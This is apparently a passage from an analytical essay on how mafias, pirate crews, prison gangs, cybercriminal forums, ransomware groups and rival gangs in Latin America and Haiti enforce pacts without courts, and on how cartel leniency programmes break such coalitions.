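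In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B get 1 each without a guarantor and 3 each with one who reliably punishes betrayal, so each would pay up to 2 for his protection. If the guarantor charges 1.5, each customer keeps 1.5 and is better off than without him. If he instead charges 2.5 and destroys the business of anyone who refuses, his customers keep only 0.5 and are worse off than without him, but they still pay. The same man can protect one customer and extort money from another, and an observer who sees only the payments may be unable to tell protection from extortion.

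Gambetta also saw that a guarantor must punish enough cheats to make his guarantee credible, but would lose his customers if they learned to trust each other. The guarantor therefore gains by maintaining some distrust, for example by letting others cheat people who have not paid for protection.

Catino, in *Mafia Organizations*, follows Gambetta in treating mafias as sellers of protection, but acknowledges that they often impose it by force. Reuter and Paoli (2020), in *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?*, give a broader account of five long-lived organisations: the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostras, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. They describe these as political bodies that claim to rule a local community, engage in many kinds of business and, with the possible exception of the American one, do not mainly aim to maximise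 profit. Unlike a seller of protection, a ruler also wants obedience from people who would never have bought anything.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Reuter and Paoli agree that all five organisations developed where governments had failed to provide security, and they list dispute settlement among the services that set mafias apart from other criminals. The accounts disagree mostly about whether a market is the right comparison.

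One way to test the market account is to see where mafias succeed when they move. Varese's *How Mafias Migrate* compares two attempts by 'Ndrangheta members to establish themselves in northern Italy, one successful and one not. Varese finds that they took root where the state did not protect important parts of the local economy and where businesses sold mainly to local customers, which created a demand for criminal protection. High trust among law-abiding residents did not keep them out. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but an account based only on the mafiosi's ambitions would not have predicted the different outcomes.

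### Courts inside Cosa Nostra

A group that enforces other people's agreements also has to settle quarrels among its own members. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022) uses declassified FBI reports from 1959 to 1977 to describe how the American Cosa Nostra did this. Its members ran their own gambling, lending and other rackets, and passed part of the proceeds up to their superiors. They did not have to share their businesses, but they were forbidden to compete directly with one another. If a member recorded a partnership with an outsider, other members had to leave that outsider alone too.

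Thompson argues that the organisation's most valuable asset was its low profile, which every member had a reason to put at risk. Suppose a member would gain 10 by shooting a rival, but each of the 20 members, including him, would lose 2 from the resulting police investigation. The investigation does 40 worth of harm in total, but the gunman bears only 2 of it, so he shoots. To prevent such shootings, the organisation banned fighting and had senior members judge disputes at hearings. Avoiding attention is also a reason to use milder penalties. Aziani and Calderoni (2026) point out that threats and beatings attract less attention than a killing and can restore compliance without removing somebody who is still useful.

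A member would accept a ruling more readily if he thought the judge was fair. Thompson finds a safeguard in the judge's financial interest, since a boss who received a share of both disputants' earnings would lose money by ruining either of them. But the share could also tempt him to favour the higher earner. Joseph Bonanno, who led a New York family for over thirty years, wrote that its business disputes rarely turned violent. He had good reason to describe his own rule that way, although Thompson also draws on reports from informants who were not trying to protect a boss's reputation.

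### Pirate articles

Mafias generally avoid putting anything in writing, but pirates in the early eighteenth century wrote down their rules and signed them. Every seafaring government treated pirates as outlaws, so they could not turn to a court, and they needed one another because a typical crew had between 80 and 250 men. *The calculus of piratical consent* (Leeson, 2009) describes these rules, called "articles", using newspapers, trial records and the accounts of former prisoners.

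Bartholomew Roberts's pirate crew adopted its articles after one member, Walter Kennedy, sailed off with several others and the crew's booty. Under the articles, the crew would leave a man on a deserted shore if he defrauded the company of as little as a dollar. If he robbed another crew member, they would slit his ears and nose and put him ashore in an inhabited but unpleasant place. Nobody could gamble for money or strike a shipmate, and men who quarrelled had to settle it on land with sword and pistol. This protected the rest of the crew, since a fight on a wooden ship full of gunpowder could kill everybody.

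The articles also discouraged hanging back in battle, which was hard to detect. A pirate who hung back ran less risk and still received his share of the plunder. Suppose a crew has 100 members, and one man's full effort adds 50 dollars to the expected plunder but gives him a 1% chance of an injury that he would count as a loss of 800 dollars. He receives 50 cents of the extra plunder and bears an expected loss of 8 dollars, so he holds back. If everyone reasons this way, the attack fails. Roberts's crew promised 800 dollars from the common stock to anyone who lost a limb. That promise spreads the expected cost of 8 dollars across the crew, so each man bears only 8 cents of it and he gains by fighting. Another crew awarded the best pistol aboard a captured ship to whoever had sighted it first.

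The pirates feared giving their captain the power to apply these rules, because many of them had served on merchant ships under officers who beat and cheated them. They let the captain command in battle but elected a quartermaster to settle disputes and oversee punishments. When the articles were unclear, a jury of crew members interpreted them. The captain and the quartermaster each received only two shares of the plunder, compared with one for an ordinary sailor, and the crew could vote a captain out at any time. One crew had thirteen captains in a single voyage. Leeson's *The Invisible Hook* reports that crews removed captains for reasons including cowardice and, in Benjamin Hornigold's case, refusing to plunder English ships.

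No outsider would enforce a pirate crew's articles, so a signature alone did not bind anyone. The articles worked because every man knew in advance what counted as cheating and what the others would do about it, which made it easier for a hundred armed men to act together against one offender, or against a captain. It also helped that the crew lived in close quarters and a thief had nowhere to go until they reached land. The articles failed when these conditions did not hold. Blackbeard wrecked his own ship, the *Queen Anne's Revenge*, and abandoned part of the crew so that he and his favourites could divide the plunder among fewer people.

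Leeson considers such betrayals exceptional and argues that the articles were genuine social contracts, because everyone who joined at the start of a voyage agreed to them. He acknowledges that some crews later forced skilled sailors to join and made some of them sign. It is hard to know how well the rules worked, because much of the evidence comes from a popular history published in the 1720s under a false name. Historians value the book but know that some of it is invented. Even if kept perfectly, the articles would have protected only those who signed them. Under one set of articles from the buccaneers, the pirates' seventeenth-century predecessors, a man who lost his right arm was owed 600 pieces of eight or six slaves.

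### Prison gangs

Prisoners also trade, lend and quarrel where no court will help them. A prisoner who sells drugs on credit cannot sue for his money, and he may not know the buyer. In his 2014 book *The Social Order of the Underworld*, the political economist David Skarbek asks why gangs came to control this trade in California, where prisons had operated for about a century without them.

Inmates in the older prisons relied on an unwritten set of norms they called the convict code, which included paying debts and not informing. A prisoner who broke the code got a bad reputation, and others refused to deal with him or attacked him. This worked as long as prisoners knew one another, but nobody can remember the reputations of thousands of strangers who keep arriving, leaving and moving between prisons. The first major gang, the Mexican Mafia, formed in 1957, and gangs grew more powerful as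 the prisons filled. California held about 25,000 prisoners in 1980 and more than 170,000 in 2006.

The reputations of a few gangs are much easier to remember. Skarbek describes a "community responsibility system", a term the economic historian Avner Greif had used for the way medieval merchants' home towns answered for their debts. If a gang member fails to pay for drugs, the seller complains to the member's gang, which may pay the debt, make the member work it off, or beat him. If the gang does nothing, other groups will stop giving credit to any of its members, and the unpaid debt may start a fight between gangs. A seller therefore needs to know which gang a buyer belongs to, but not whether the buyer himself is honest.

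The system puts the whole gang's credit at risk if any member misbehaves, which explains why gangs control their own people so closely. They check a newcomer's record, discourage members from running up debts and punish those who start unauthorised fights. A prisoner who wants nothing to do with gangs may still have to join a group, usually one of his own race, because others will not deal with him unless someone takes responsibility for his behaviour.

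Skarbek's explanation predicts that gangs should matter less where prisoners can keep track of individuals. He finds support in California's women's prisons, which hold far fewer people and have not developed comparable gangs, and in England, where prisons are smaller and inmates often know people from the same area. These comparisons are suggestive, but the prisons also differ in other ways. California's men's prisons took in many street gang members, and officials' decisions about how to house different racial groups may have strengthened the gangs.

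A prison gang can extend its rule outside prison. Reuter and Paoli report that the Primeiro Comando da Capital in São Paulo began as a group of prisoners protecting themselves. Within about 25 years, it had developed a formal structure, gained partial control of drug markets, and set up an alternative justice system in parts of Brazil. Its power outside prison makes its promises and threats more credible inside, since most criminals can expect to return to prison or have friends there.

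### Partners who know only a nickname

Most of these methods depend on tracking down a partner who has cheated. Online, a criminal may know a partner only by a nickname, and the partner may live in another country. Violence is rarely possible, and an anonymous cheat who is caught can come back the next day under a new name.

The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus interviewed more than 200 people, including police officers and former cybercriminals, for his 2018 book *Industry of Anonymity*, which describes how cybercriminals manage to trade without courts. Customers trust the history attached to a nickname rather than the unknown person behind it, so an established nickname works like a brand that its owner cannot easily replace. This makes the nickname a hostage, but only if a new one is worth much less. Forums raise the value of an old name by charging entry fees, requiring existing members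 to vouch for newcomers, or treating newcomers with suspicion.

Forums also offer escrow. Suppose a seller asks 100 for stolen passwords that are worth 150 to the buyer. Whoever pays or delivers first risks the other disappearing. With escrow, the buyer sends the 100 to a trusted third party, who tells the seller that the money has arrived. The seller then delivers the passwords, and the third party releases the payment, minus a fee, once the buyer has checked them, so neither side gains by disappearing.

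If a buyer and seller disagree about whether the passwords work, they can ask the forum's administrators to settle it. The complainant posts chat logs and payment records, the other party replies, and an administrator decides. The usual penalty is a ban and a public label of "ripper", the slang for a cheat. This hurts an established seller much more than a newcomer, who has almost nothing to lose.

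Escrow shifts the temptation to cheat from the buyer and seller to the person holding the money. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest online drug markets, vanished with about $12 million in bitcoin that they were holding for buyers and sellers. An administrator will stay honest only while the fees he expects to earn are worth more than the money he could steal today. As his reputation improves, people leave more money with him, so he can steal more.

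Lusthaus also found that cybercriminals are often only partly anonymous to one another. Many work with people they know in person, sometimes from the same town or school, and others eventually meet partners they first knew online. They give up some protection from the police, but they gain older ways to enforce a promise, such as knowing where a partner lives.

### The $22 million ransom

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Commonly, a group of operators supplies the software, a payment system and a website for publishing stolen data. Partners called affiliates break into victims' networks, and the operators and affiliates split the ransom. Either side can cheat the other, and they may never learn each other's names.

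Ransomware operators have put up deposits as hostages to attract affiliates. In 2020 the group REvil deposited $1 million in bitcoin on a Russian-language forum to show that it was serious. DarkSide made a similar deposit. It shut down in May 2021 after attacking the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and affiliates who said it owed them money filed claims with the forum's administrators. A $1 million deposit can secure debts of about that size but does little to prevent a much larger theft.

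In February 2024 an affiliate of the group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. On 3 March a user called Notchy complained on a criminal forum that he had carried out the attack and that ALPHV had closed his account and kept all the money. Two days later ALPHV's website displayed a notice saying the police had seized the site. The notice was a copy of an earlier one, and Britain's National Crime Agency, which it named, denied any involvement. The operators then shut down.

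The payment appeared on the public bitcoin ledger, and UnitedHealth's chief executive confirmed it to Congress. The claim that ALPHV cheated its partner comes mainly from the partner, but the false seizure notice is hard to explain unless the operators were trying to leave with the money.

ALPHV had recently promised affiliates 90% of each ransom, so Notchy could expect about $19.8 million of the $22 million, and the operators $2.2 million. The operators kept it all, gaining an extra $19.8 million. American agencies had estimated that ALPHV's affiliates collected nearly $300 million in the 22 months to September 2023. A 10% share of that would be about $1.4 million a month, so the operators would have needed more than 14 further months of such income to make honesty as profitable. Cheating was more profitable if they thought the police had more than about a 6% chance of closing them down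 each month.

ALPHV's operators had reason to think the group's future was short. The FBI had broken into its network and seized its websites in December 2023, and ALPHV had raised its affiliates' share to try to keep them from leaving. The higher share reduced the operators' income from each honest deal and increased what they could gain by stealing an affiliate's share. The calculation is rough, because ALPHV had charged up to 20% on smaller ransoms and its later income was uncertain, but the unusually large payment arrived when the operators had less future income to lose.

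UnitedHealth did not get what it had paid for either. Notchy said he still had the stolen data, and in April 2024 a newer group, RansomHub, demanded money for what it said was the same data. The company had no way to make criminals prove they had deleted every copy.

RansomHub instead let affiliates collect the ransom themselves and then pass on 10% to the operators. On a $22 million ransom, this reduced the most that one side could steal from the other from $19.8 million, the affiliate's share, to $2.2 million, the operators' share. RansomHub's websites still went offline at the start of April 2025, and many of its affiliates moved to other groups, particularly Qilin.

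A rival, DragonForce, said that RansomHub had joined it. DragonForce had begun calling itself a cartel in March 2025, although it did not fix prices or divide territory. It let affiliates use its equipment under their own brands in return for 20% of each ransom. In September 2025 it announced an alliance with Qilin and with LockBit, which was trying to recover from a police operation the year before. The announcement did not bind the three groups, since none of them had put up anything it would forfeit by breaking the agreement.

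## Pacts between rival gangs

A pact between two gangs lasts only if neither gains by breaking it. When three or more gangs make a pact, some of them may also leave together for a better deal, even if nobody has cheated.

### When three gangs can share a city

Suppose gangs A, B and C share a city that brings in 100, and any two of them could drive out the third and take everything. If they split the money equally, A and B can do better by expelling C and taking 50 each. C then has nothing, so it would gain by offering A 60 to change sides and keeping the other 40. B can respond by offering C 50 to abandon A, and the gangs can go on switching partners indefinitely.

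No division of the money can keep every pair of gangs from leaving. A and B would need at least 100 between them, as would B and C, and A and C. Those three totals add up to at least 300 and count each gang's share twice, so the gangs would need at least 150 to share, and they have only 100.

The result changes if expelling a rival causes heavy losses. Suppose two gangs would lose 40 in a war against the third and so could secure only 60. An equal split gives each pair about 67, so no pair gains by leaving the pact. Unequal splits can also last, as long as no gang gets more than 40. If A took 45, B and C would have 55 between them and could get 60 by joining forces against A.

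Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no member or group of members can improve on by leaving. With three gangs, the core is empty if any two of them can secure more than two thirds of the total. Two rivals who know each other's strength can reach a deal whenever fighting would cause them any loss, but three gangs can do so only if a war would cause two attackers losses worth at least a third of the prize.

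Gangs may avoid war even when the core is empty. The calculation assumes that gangs who leave a pact together will keep their promises to each other, but A might refuse C's offer of 60 because it expects C to desert it for B. Gangs may also fight when a stable division exists, if they misjudge what they could win by fighting.

### Medellín's bargaining table

In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) count about 350 street gangs, called combos, in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, and about 400 in the metropolitan area. A combo typically has 15 to 40 salaried members and controls a few blocks, where it usually has a monopoly on selling drugs. Above the combos are 17 to 19 larger groups, often called razones, which supply them with drugs and act as their military allies. Most combos still choose their own leaders and keep their own profits.

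This structure reduces the number of parties that have to bargain. Four hundred gangs form 79,800 pairs, any of which could quarrel or make a separate deal, while 17 form only 136. Merging would reduce the number of parties further, but Blattman and colleagues give several reasons why the gangs don't merge. A large organisation is more vulnerable to a single arrest or informant, its bosses cannot easily supervise work that depends on knowing a neighbourhood, and few criminals know how to manage one.

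Between 2009 and 2012, two leaders of the razones fought for control of the city, and every other criminal group sided with one or the other. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Christopher Blattman, Benjamin Lessing and Santiago Tobón write that because of the war, newspapers printed the bosses' photographs, police and journalists began to trace their money, and many bosses went to prison. After this experience, the razones set up an informal bargaining table and governing board in 2012, which the authorities usually call La Oficina, "the office". The razones call their agreement the Pacto del Fusil, or "rifle pact".

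Other accounts give a different date and different parties. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who controls Medellín?* describes a July 2013 truce between the Oficina, its name for one side in the conflict, and the Urabeños, a rival trafficking organisation. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the two had divided territory, agreed to share smuggling routes, and arranged for the Urabeños to sell the Oficina cocaine at cost. The board and the truce may have been separate agreements or two parts of one settlement.

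Medellín's murder rate dropped from 52 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 38 in 2013. InSight Crime's *Medellin homicide rate down 60 from 2012* (2013) reports 44 murders in October 2013, down from 121 in October 2012. Officials credited better policing and more spending on security, while a local research group, the Popular Training Institute, credited the truce. The security measures and the truce came at about the same time, so the city's totals cannot show which mattered more.

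The razones mediate between combos and enforce their agreements, which addresses several causes of bargaining failure. According to Blattman and colleagues, they give combos a place to exchange information, which makes a war over a misunderstanding less likely. They enforce borders and contracts, so a combo that makes a concession today has less reason to fear a new demand tomorrow. They also threaten and discipline combo leaders who fight out of anger or for revenge, or who ignore the harm their wars do to others. The razones have a reason to prevent wars, because people buy fewer drugs during them.

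The Modern War Institute article argues that Colombia's government helped strengthen the pact by holding senior gang leaders in the same cell blocks, where they could talk face to face and develop some trust. Imprisoned leaders can also threaten men who are still free, most of whom expect to go to prison at some point.

In 2019 two factions of razones came close to war, and killings rose. In a single week, the authorities brought imprisoned leaders from different parts of the country to one cell and held them there for a few days with an intermediary they trusted. Within a month the homicide rate returned to its earlier level. The timing suggests the meeting helped, though a sudden rise in killings can also subside on its own.

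Most of what researchers know about the board comes from criminals. For *Gang rule*, Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 groups, about half of them in prison, and tried to confirm most points with two or three sources. Those who agreed to talk were not a random sample. Some openly hoped to negotiate with the government and complained that it underestimated their strength, so they had a motive to exaggerate how well they could control violence.

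### Agreeing on the price of marijuana

The razones also help combos fix drug prices. Blattman and colleagues give an example from Barrio Antioquia, the city's largest retail drug market, which has 56 selling points, 34 managers and seven combos. A new, high-quality type of marijuana was scarce at first and sold for about $1 a packet. As growers produced more of it, the wholesale price fell, and one selling point cut its price to about $0.66. The others complained to the razón, which called a meeting. The sellers discussed how best to respond to the increase in supply, and all of them adopted the lower price.

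The seller who broke ranks got his way, but this may not have been a defeat for the cartel. A cartel's most profitable price usually falls when its costs fall, because it can then make money from customers who would not have paid the old price. The seller may have noticed this before the others did. Like the sugar refiners' meetings, this meeting let the members distinguish a sensible response to lower costs from an attempt to steal customers, and they avoided a price war.

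The example is weaker evidence that the sellers overcharged their customers. Competing shops would also have matched a rival's lower price, and the account omits the wholesale price, so nobody can calculate the sellers' profit on a packet. The complaint and the meeting are better evidence of collusion than the price.

### Medellín since the end of the talks

Colombia's previous president, Gustavo Petro, negotiated with many kinds of armed groups, including Medellín's gangs, under a policy called "Total Peace". Sur's *La Paz Urbana en Medellín y el Valle de Aburrá*, a sympathetic account of the talks, describes a pact signed in June 2025. It credits the pact with getting 2,000 children and teenagers out of criminal groups, and lists commitments to reduce killings, remove the invisible borders between gang territories and stop selling drugs near schools.

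Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, reversed the policy soon after taking office in August 2026. His government moved the gang leaders held in Itagüí prison, just outside Medellín, to prisons around the country. *El primer golpe del gobierno de Abelardo* (Yepes Vidal, 2026) puts their number at 117 and reports that the government also closed the wing they had shared. *Esta es la lista completa de los 104 peces gordos del crimen* (Matta Colorado, 2026) counts 104, including heads of La Oficina. *¡Les 'pateó el tablero'! De La Espriella acabó los diálogos* (Noreña, 2026) reports that in early September the president formally ended the talks with the gangs and ordered extraditions.

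These measures could weaken the pact. If meeting in prison helped the leaders settle disputes, separating them should make disputes more likely to turn violent. A leader who expects to spend the rest of his life in an American prison also has less to gain from peace in Medellín.

So far there has been no war. Semana's *Septiembre fue el mes menos violento de los últimos 50 años* (2026) reports that Medellín had its least violent month in 50 years just after the transfers. Killings then rose, with 14 in the first 16 days of November compared with 8 a year earlier, according to Minuto30's *Homicidios en Medellín aumentaron 75 % en los primeros 16 días* (2026). But the rest of the month was quieter, and November ended with 23 killings, the same as in 2025. Minuto30's *Medellín sin homicidios en la alborada* (2026) puts the year's total at 223 by the end of November, down from 297.

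The peace has therefore outlasted the talks by about three months. The pact predates the talks and never depended on them, so it may well have survived too. But homicide counts cannot show whether the board still meets, and three months gives gangs little time to test one another's borders.

### El Salvador's two agreements

Researchers had an unusually good opportunity in El Salvador to measure how a gang pact affects everyone else. The country had the world's highest murder rate in 2015, at 103 per 100,000 people, largely because of the war between MS-13 and Barrio 18. The two gangs have made peace twice, once with the government's help and once without.

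El Salvador's government negotiated the first truce in March 2012, and murders fell by more than half within a month. Opposition grew within the government and among the public. Brown and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of Salvadorans said the truce mainly benefited the gangs and only 16% said it benefited the population. The government called off the truce in June 2013. After the 2014 election, a new government went back to confronting the gangs by force, and violence rose.

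Religious leaders helped the gangs negotiate the pact of March 2016, and its 12-member coordinating committee dealt with violations. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one representative said. By discussing such shootings, the committee could keep one person from restarting the war.

Homicides fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed fairly level through 2019, when the pact was apparently still in force. The government, which had introduced harsh new measures in the prisons in April 2016, took credit for the fall. It could end the 2012 truce by withdrawing its support, but it had no such role in the 2016 pact, which may help explain why the later pact lasted longer. Two cases are too few to show that gangs keep agreements better when they make them alone.

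Brown and colleagues studied the pact's effect on extortion using the records of a large wholesale distributor that delivered food, household goods and medicines throughout the country. When a gang stopped one of the distributor's trucks, the driver called the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang's representative and recorded it. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019, ranging from $0.50 to $140. Trucks that paid extortion paid an average of about $16 a day, roughly half of what the driver cost the company.

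The pact should have mattered most where the gangs had been fighting each other. Brown and colleagues identified these places from police records of which gang committed each homicide. For each municipality, they squared each gang's share of the two gangs' homicides over the previous three years and added the squares. The sum is 0.5 if each gang committed half of the killings and 1 if one gang committed all of them. They treated the quarter of municipalities with the highest scores as uncontested and the rest as contested.

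They then compared how payments changed in the two groups. Suppose the average payment rises from $8 to $10 in contested areas and from $8 to $8.20 in uncontested ones. The pact's estimated effect is $1.80, the difference between the two increases, because whatever raised payments by 20 cents in uncontested areas would presumably have raised them by the same amount in contested ones.

By this method, the pact raised extortion payments by about 20%. The increase became statistically significant after about four months and exceeded 20% after about a year. The gangs demanded more each time they stopped a truck, but they did not stop trucks more often. Arrests for gang-related threats also rose, while arrests for other threats did not. This fits the theory that the gangs moved men from fighting each other to collecting money.

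The distributor passed the higher payments on to its customers. On deliveries near where a gang had collected a payment, the distributor's margin rose by about 12%, or nearly $1 for each extra dollar of extortion. The increase was largest for staple foods, probably because people cannot easily do without them. Pharmacies in contested areas raised medicine prices by about 8%, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses treated with such medicines rose by about 9%.

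### How convincing the Salvadoran estimate is

Brown and colleagues look at changes over time to avoid mistaking a municipality's wealth for an effect of competition. Gangs fight hardest over the places with the most money to extort, so before the pact they collected more extortion in contested places. Comparing contested and uncontested places in that period might therefore wrongly suggest that competition raises extortion and peace lowers it.

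They assume that without the pact, payments would have followed the same path in contested and uncontested areas. Payments followed similar paths before the pact. Afterwards, gang homicides fell in contested areas and barely changed in uncontested ones, while domestic violence, petty theft and robbery showed no significant effect. The estimate stays similar when they compare stretches of the same delivery route, allow for a police programme that began in some areas in 2015, or identify contested areas by imprisoned gang members' home addresses instead of homicides. Moving the dividing line between contested and uncontested areas gives estimates from 18% to 30%.

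The main remaining weakness of the comparison is that contested areas were more developed. If gangs could charge more in richer places after April 2016 for some other reason, the comparison would overstate the pact's effect. Brown and colleagues found no significant change in household income, household spending or light visible at night, which is evidence against one such reason, that businesses prospered once the shooting stopped. The harsher prison measures applied to both gangs across the country, so they are unlikely to explain why extortion rose more in contested areas.

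The payments also come from a single distributor, which had its own security team and may have bargained better or worse than a small shop would. However, pharmacies raised their prices by similar amounts for medicines from other distributors, so the effect was probably not limited to this one. Brown and colleagues suspect that the 2012 truce had a similar effect on extortion, which is plausible, but they did not estimate it.

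### Less violence or weaker gangs

Blattman, Lessing and Tobón say governments face a "terrible trade-off" between more violence and stronger gangs. Peace lets gangs sell more drugs, collude on prices and spend less on fighting. It can also protect them from the police, because a mayor whose city has few murders may not want to risk a war by arresting the people who keep the peace.

Brown and colleagues roughly estimate that the cost of higher extortion in El Salvador cancelled out much, and perhaps all, of the benefit from fewer killings. This estimate depends on the monetary value they assign to a life. Economists usually infer such values from what people will pay or accept for a change in risk, so the values tend to be lower in poor countries. The calculation also combines harms to different people. The young men the pact saved gained far more than any shopper lost, but there were many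 more shoppers.

In Medellín, stronger gangs also govern. In 31% of the low- and middle-income neighbourhoods that Blattman and colleagues surveyed in 2019, residents reported that the local gang, or combo, responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. Only 46% of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Businesses that paid the combo for security typically paid about $2 a week. Although 89% of businesses disapproved of such fees, only 27% thought they were too high.

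Sending in more officials does not necessarily displace the gangs. In 1987 Medellín redrew its district boundaries, which left some blocks closer than their neighbours to police stations and other security offices. Three decades later, residents of blocks left 400 metres closer reported 23% more gang rule than residents of otherwise similar blocks nearby. Gang leaders said they keep order partly to give the police fewer reasons to come in and disrupt drug sales. The effect seems concentrated in neighbourhoods with profitable drug markets, which supports this explanation.

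How a pact between gangs affects residents depends on how the gangs make their money. A combo that sells drugs on a street corner has a reason to keep its neighbours safe and fairly content. Salvadoran gangs had hardly any retail drug trade to protect, lived mainly on extortion and did little to settle residents' disputes, so a pact that freed their members from fighting did less for residents.

Governments may not notice the trade-off, because they count murders every month but rarely measure gangs' profits or power. Blattman, Lessing and Tobón recommend combining strong penalties for killing with measures to reduce gangs' income, such as treating addiction or legalising some drugs. El Salvador has since reduced both killings and extortion, but in a way that caused serious harm. Beginning in March 2022, the government used emergency powers to jail more than 80,000 people, many of them without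 a trial.

### The split in the Sinaloa Cartel

Mexico's Sinaloa Cartel was an alliance of trafficking families that shared routes, contacts and protection. By 2024, Ismael Zambada, one of the cartel's founders, led one of its two most powerful factions. The sons of another leader, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, led the other, known as Los Chapitos. Guzmán himself was serving a life sentence in the United States.

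On 25 July 2024, American agents arrested Zambada and one of the sons, Joaquín Guzmán López, when they landed at a small airport near El Paso, Texas. In a letter that his lawyer released, Zambada said that Guzmán López had invited him to a meeting, then had him seized and flown across the border. The two men's accounts remained in dispute until December 2025, when Guzmán López pleaded guilty to drug charges and admitted the abduction. American prosecutors said they had not approved it.

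Open fighting between the factions began in Sinaloa's capital, Culiacán, in September 2024 and killed well over a thousand people in its first year. The factions had been partners for decades, and a war was likely to hurt both badly. But after the abduction, Zambada's followers had little reason to trust any promise from Los Chapitos, and some also wanted revenge. Guzmán López may have hoped for a shorter prison sentence, which no partner in Sinaloa could have offered him.

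In 2025 American officials and journalists reported that Los Chapitos, who were losing ground, had allied with the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, a longstanding enemy of the Sinaloa Cartel. Los Chapitos had supposedly given up territory in return for money and weapons. The reported deal resembles the three-gang example, in which C offers A 60 to change sides. The alliance is much less certain than the abduction or the war, because the claim comes largely from officials and unnamed sources and neither group has published any terms.

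### Brazil's short truce

Brazil's two largest criminal organisations, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) from São Paulo and the Comando Vermelho from Rio de Janeiro, both began as prison gangs. They were on peaceful terms for about two decades until they fell out in 2016. The following January, the two groups and their allies fought each other in several prisons, in massacres that killed more than a hundred inmates.

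In February 2025 Brazilian newspapers published messages, apparently from the two groups' leaders, that ordered members to stop attacking each other. Prosecutors in São Paulo treated the truce as genuine. They believed the leaders wanted to campaign together against the strict rules in federal prisons, which isolate them from visitors and their organisations. If so, the two groups shared an interest in opposing the state while remaining rivals in the drug trade.

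The truce lasted until late April, when new messages announced its end. The messages and the prosecutors' assessment are reasonable evidence that the leaders made an agreement and then ended it. It is less clear how far members obeyed, because both organisations work through affiliates in many states, some of which care more about local feuds than about prison rules for national leaders. Officials also suspected the groups of planning to share trafficking routes, but they had little time to do so in a truce of about ten weeks.

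### Haiti's Viv Ansanm

A common enemy can make a coalition stable by reducing what its members could get by leaving. Suppose the police launch an offensive against the three gangs in the earlier example. Together the gangs can keep 90, but any two of them alone could keep only 50. An equal split gives each gang 30 and each pair 60, so no pair gains by leaving. If the police withdraw and any two gangs can take all 100, the core is empty again.

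For years, Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, had two rival gang alliances, G9 and G-Pèp. In July 2022 they fought for control of Cité Soleil, a poor district, and the United Nations counted more than 470 people killed, injured or missing in about ten days. In September 2023 the G9 leader Jimmy Chérizier, a former police officer known as Barbecue, announced that the gangs had united under the name Viv Ansanm, Haitian Creole for "living together", but they were soon fighting one another again.

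The alliance revived at the end of February 2024, while Prime Minister Ariel Henry was in Kenya arranging for a foreign police force to fight the gangs. Gangs from both sides attacked police stations, the international airport and the two main prisons in the area, from which more than 4,000 inmates escaped. Henry could not return to the capital, and on 11 March he announced that he would resign. The attacks are well documented, and gangs still at war with each other probably could not have carried them out at the same time.

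Peace between these gangs did not make Haiti safer. According to the United Nations, more than 5,600 people died in gang-related violence in 2024, about a thousand more than the year before. In El Salvador, the gangs used their pact to divide existing territory, and killings fell, but Viv Ansanm's members used theirs to attack the state and take new territory from residents. By 2025, UN officials estimated that gangs controlled at least 85% of the capital.

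The coalition's other sources of support are more disputed. Chérizier presents it as a revolutionary movement against a corrupt elite, while the United States and Canada have imposed sanctions on Haitian politicians and businessmen whom they accuse of financing gangs. Several of the accused deny this, and governments can impose sanctions without proving their accusations at trial. The United States designated Viv Ansanm a terrorist organisation in May 2025, but the designation does not show how tightly its leaders control the member gangs, which keep their own territories and income.

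The threat of a foreign force may help explain why the second alliance lasted longer than the first. The Kenyan-led mission began to arrive in June 2024, and in September 2025 the United Nations Security Council approved a larger force to replace it. The gangs may also have stayed together because each could expand by taking neighbourhoods and roads from the government instead of from another gang.

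## How outsiders break criminal coalitions and cartels

Pressure from an outside enemy can hold a coalition together, as it may have done in Haiti. But authorities can split a coalition by treating its members differently. Their main tool is leniency, a reduced penalty for the member who reports the others.

### The race to confess

Suppose firms A and B run a cartel. The fine is 10 each, and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching them without help, so each firm expects to pay 2 in fines if neither reports. Without leniency, a firm that reported the cartel would pay the fine of 10, so neither reports. Now suppose the first firm to report gets immunity and the other pays 10. If both report at once, each has an even chance of being first. If continuing the cartel is worth 1 to each firm, the payoffs are as follows.

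| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| A reports | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

Leniency has put A and B in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by reporting, whether or not the other reports, so both report and lose 5 each on average. They would have lost only 1 each if both had stayed silent.

A firm gains by reporting a silent partner whenever continuing the cartel is worth less than 2. If it is worth 3, each firm gains 1 if both stay silent, so A has no reason to report a partner it trusts. But A loses 10 if B reports first, so A does better to report once it thinks the chance of that is more than one in six. A rumour that raises A's estimate above that level can end even a profitable cartel.

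The race depends on rewarding only the first to report. If latecomers also got immunity, A could safely wait until B had confessed and then confess too. Everyone would also escape the fine, so it would no longer deter anyone from joining a cartel.

An investigation can start the race to report in a cartel that had been stable. If it raises the chance of conviction from 20% to 60%, the expected penalty for staying silent rises to 6. That is more than the 3 the cartel is worth to each firm, so each gains by reporting even if its partner stays silent. In the European Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, 184 of the 338 leniency applications came after an investigation had opened.

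Since 1993, the United States has guaranteed amnesty to the first qualifying firm to report a cartel, and many other countries have followed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* gives the example of a European truck cartel. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. Some of them got reductions based on how early and how fully they cooperated.

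### American cartels after 1993

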